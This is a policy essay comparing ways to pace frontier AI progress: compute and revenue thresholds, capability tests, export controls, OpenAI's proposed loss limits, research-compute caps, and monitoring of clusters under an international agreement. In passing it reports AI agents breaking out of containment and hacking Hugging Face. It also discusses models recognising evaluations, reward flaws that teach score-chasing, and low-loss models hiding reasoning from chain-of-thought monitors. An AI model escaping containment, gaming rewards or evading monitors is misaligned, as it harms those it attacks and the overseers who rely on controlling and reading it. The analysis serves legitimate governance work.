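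Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, used the disclosure to argue for a lower compute threshold. IT之家 reports that he called 10²⁶ a starting point, which Anthropic accepted when it supported SB 53, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently, and he considers that reasonable. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, not only the size of a training run.

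Better methods would make up for a tenfold cut in roughly one to two years, or in less than seven months at MIRI's catch-up rate, which is more relevant for followers.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the proposal on 30 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, so it would cover developers of much weaker systems. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, which would favor the incumbents.

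The factor of 100 does not fit Anthropic, whose frontier models mostly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sacks's objection about cost is stronger, but a revenue test answers most of it. Under SB 53, a start-up that spends $22 million on a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would not have to publish a safety framework unless its revenue passed $500 million, though it would have the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

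A lower compute threshold might not have covered the incident that McCandlish cites to support one. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. McCandlish says the rules did not cover the incident because they rely on a compute threshold. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on the harm as well as the model. A loss of control, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If that clause excluded the hack, lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would have made no difference. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

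Developers can also get around a compute threshold by changing what they count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate training examples and another 8 × 10²⁵ to train a model on them. Under the EU's approach, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁶. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, RL and other modifications, but not data generation, so a company could argue that its total is 8 × 10²⁵ and its model is exempt. Distillation raises the same problem, because most of the useful compute went into a larger model. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

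Checking any of these totals requires the developer's records, because outside estimates are often wrong by several times.

### Rules that follow the company

A regulatory trigger based on the company avoids the need to measure each training run. Revenue is the easiest quantity to verify, because auditors already check it and false accounts carry penalties. Efficiency gains don't lower a company's revenue, but they let companies with little revenue build models that once required a lot. Because the cost of matching a given model can fall about fourfold a year, a laboratory with rich backers and few customers could soon afford to match it with revenue far below $500 million.

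Z.ai spent very little of its compute budget on serving customers in early 2025, so its sales were probably small. A company could also keep its best model for internal use, where the model would earn no revenue directly.

Research spending is the better measure of who might produce the next dangerous capability, because it rises before the model exists and part of it funds algorithmic progress. But it is harder to check, because company accounts rarely separate R&D compute from the rest. A regulator would need a legal definition of R&D compute and an auditor who can apply it.

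### Capability tests and limits on the pace of progress

A capability test measures the outcome, so it covers gains from all three drivers, including gains that nobody outside the company knows about. It would have caught the leading Claude models whatever they cost to train. But evaluators cannot test a model until the developer has trained it, and the result may understate what the model can do. The developer could use weak tools or a small budget, or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which Pachocki expects to happen more often. Tests also become too easy, as METR's did with Mythos Preview.

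Kaplan argues that capability scores are still harder to game than loss. According to 机器之心's summary of his reasoning, a company that wants to look weaker on a broad index has to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching the lie.

Three proposals in the US Congress rely on evaluations. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and that none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that applies at release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026.

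The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further than the others in regulating the pace of AI progress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. In that time, efficiency would improve 5x at the slow rate, 15x at the middle rate and 32x at the fast rate, so writing a compute figure into the text would be unwise.

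Enforcing a limit on capability growth requires measuring capability precisely enough to detect violations. Suppose the government allowed 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, about half the recent pace. A strong model's score is usually uncertain by 4 points, which equals six months of permitted progress, so a company accused of exceeding the limit by 3 points could reasonably blame measurement error. Limits measured over two years would be easier to enforce, but it would take longer to stop a company that exceeded them.

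Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a law of this general kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without human oversight), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research. This would cover the internal models that release-based rules miss, and an embedded evaluator could check compliance.

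Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. If methods improve 6x a year, the same chips can accomplish about 1.23 times as much after six weeks. The delay is useful for safety work, but it also lets the company start pretraining with better methods.

### Export controls on chips and on methods

Chip export controls limit how much computing power foreign developers can buy. Customs and licensing officials can verify much of what these developers buy, and the main ways around the rules are smuggling chips and renting them abroad. The controls delay foreign developers less when methods improve faster, and they don't restrict developers in the exporting country.

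China has drafted controls on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a list of 23 technologies, published on 16 October, that includes models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies from deploying listed models overseas. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

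These controls are the closest any government has come to treating algorithms as goods that need a licence, and the exemptions show how hard that is. Customers abroad can still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Chinese methods have reached the rest of the world mainly through these routes. Officials can check a contract that transfers a model or a cluster design, but not what an engineer remembers after changing jobs. The controls would not slow algorithmic progress inside China. They could slow only the spread of methods that their owners were already keeping secret.

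### OpenAI's proposal for common loss limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he also proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Under the proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, the industry would set the next limit.

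He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower pace before February 2026, it would take a year and a half to reach 0.70. If the fast trend holds, a limit in that range would restrict OpenAI almost at once.

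Pachocki chose loss because the methods behind AI mostly build on one process, training a model to predict an enormous body of text. 机器之心 lists the practical advantages he sees. Loss reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and evaluators can measure it before RL begins. Loss also improves with better algorithms, so a developer that gets more from each operation reaches a loss limit with fewer operations, whereas a compute threshold would let it continue. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and METR's Ajeya Cotra also welcomed the idea.

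A limit on loss can only apply across developers if they measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token lower. If a rival cuts the same text into 1.5 times as many tokens, a model that predicts as well as one at 0.70 will score 0.47, and will appear to be far past a limit of 0.68 that it has not reached. Several OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. Evaluators would also need secret test text that no developer had trained on.

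Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on loss would push developers to apply much heavier RL to smaller pretrained models. Developers could even slip ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. The rule would also stop the wrong models. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan thinks the shift would leave models just as capable but make them more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. A flaw in the reward for one of them can teach the model to chase scores instead of doing what people want, and heavier optimisation makes this worse. Some recent alignment incidents involved broken environments. Models with stronger pretraining also seem to generalise better from alignment training, though Kaplan's evidence from Anthropic's models is preliminary.

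OpenAI has the opposite worry. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat harder to read. A low-loss model could therefore hide more from a monitor that relies on reading its reasoning. Kaplan concedes the trend and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that monitors also improve when they are built on stronger pretrained models, and he considers unrestricted RL the greater risk. Neither company has published an experiment that directly compares the two risks.

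There is better evidence on how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Ivanov found that about half the progress of open-weight models came without any improvement in loss. If leading developers behaved similarly, a binding limit would roughly halve their pace at first, but the slowdown would shrink once they moved researchers and chips from pretraining to RL.

Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries developers would use the waiting time to find better training methods. At 6x a year, a company held at the limit for a year would have a sixfold gain ready to use on the day the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, sees this as the basic fault in any limit on finished models. He argues that algorithms keep accumulating, and that a rival who steals them can end the pause for everyone. Like Kaplan, he thinks developers could easily game the measure. Davidmanheim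 thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. He would begin with a full stop to training until developers had agreed on rules.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early-warning measure and adding four others: capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, how much AI speeds up AI research, and the share of that research that people oversee. This would close the RL gap, but the line would then depend on several measures that need judgement instead of one number that everyone can compare, making it easier for companies to argue that they have not crossed it.

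### Capping research compute

Stein-Perlman prefers capping the compute that companies use for research, as Dean and Larsen propose. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, capabilities R&D takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. The company keeps its chips and its revenue, which should make the rule easier to accept than one that leaves chips idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the compute figures in each company's SB 53 safety framework until financial filings can include them.

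The argument for this kind of cap is that fewer experiments mean slower gains in efficiency, the driver of progress that outsiders cannot see. Greenblatt's formula, which raises R&D compute to the power of 0.45, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Reducing R&D's share of compute from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the original R&D compute. Since 0.30^0.45 is 0.58, software progress, measured on a log scale, would run at 58% of its former pace.

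| Efficiency gain without the cap | With R&D compute cut from 66% to 20% | If AI also doubles researchers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| 6x a year | 2.8x | 4.6x |
| 10x a year | 3.8x | 7.1x |

The last column multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, for the extra research labour. This labour is the cap's serious weakness, because the cap does not restrain AI that makes researchers more productive. The formula may understate the cap's effect if labour is a poor substitute for compute, and overstate it if researchers learn to get more from small experiments.

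The cap also goes out of date quickly if lawmakers write it as a share of a company's compute. If total compute grows 4x a year, 20% of the company's chips would match its original quantity of R&D compute in about ten months. A cap in H100-equivalents avoids this, although better chips and software would still let each unit do more over time.

Verification requires an outside auditor to have the complete job records. If extra research went undetected within the 6% error that Dean and Larsen think achievable, progress would run at 66% of the original pace instead of 58%, which is tolerable. Hidden clusters would be worse, because they would not appear in the records.

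### Why monitored compute has to keep widening

An international agreement has the same problem, with less trust between the parties. Suppose governments agree to monitor every cluster that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which takes about 52,000 H100s and 73 MW of IT power. As methods improve, smaller and smaller clusters can produce the capability the agreement was meant to control.

| Years after the agreement | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
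|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52,000 chips, 73 MW | 52,000 chips, 73 MW | 52,000 chips, 73 MW |
| 1 | 17,000 chips, 24 MW | 8,700 chips, 12 MW | 5,200 chips, 7 MW |
| 2 | 5,800 chips, 8 MW | 1,400 chips, 2 MW | 520 chips, 0.7 MW |
| 3 | 1,900 chips, 2.7 MW | 240 chips, 0.3 MW | 52 chips, 73 kW |

Satellites stop finding data centres reliably below 10 MW. The cluster drops below that size after 22 months at 3x, 13 months at 6x and 10 months at 10x, and newer chips would shorten those times. After that, inspectors would have to rely on chip registers, electricity records and informants. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their layers of verification, and these programmes may be the only layer that could reveal a new algorithm before anyone used it in a large run.

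backslashN raised this problem about Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development by agreement. Plan A would have developers share their algorithmic advances publicly, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Sharing removes the need to police secret methods, which inspectors could hardly do anyway. But it also gives each new method to anyone running a hidden cluster. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored computing becomes dangerous sooner than the plan assumed. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan's authors had modelled, so a pause could not last as long.

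Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching Fable 5 would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. If he is right, today's monitoring limit would still catch a covert attempt, but with no margin left. The table shows how soon the limit would have to come down.

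A cap on research compute would give inspectors more time to extend their coverage to smaller sites. If it slowed efficiency gains from 6x to 2.8x a year, the cluster would take 23 months instead of 13 to shrink below 10 MW. The delay depends on the cap applying to nearly everyone who does leading research. If one major country stayed out and published its methods, inspectors would have to extend their coverage as fast as that country improved efficiency. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have so far agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
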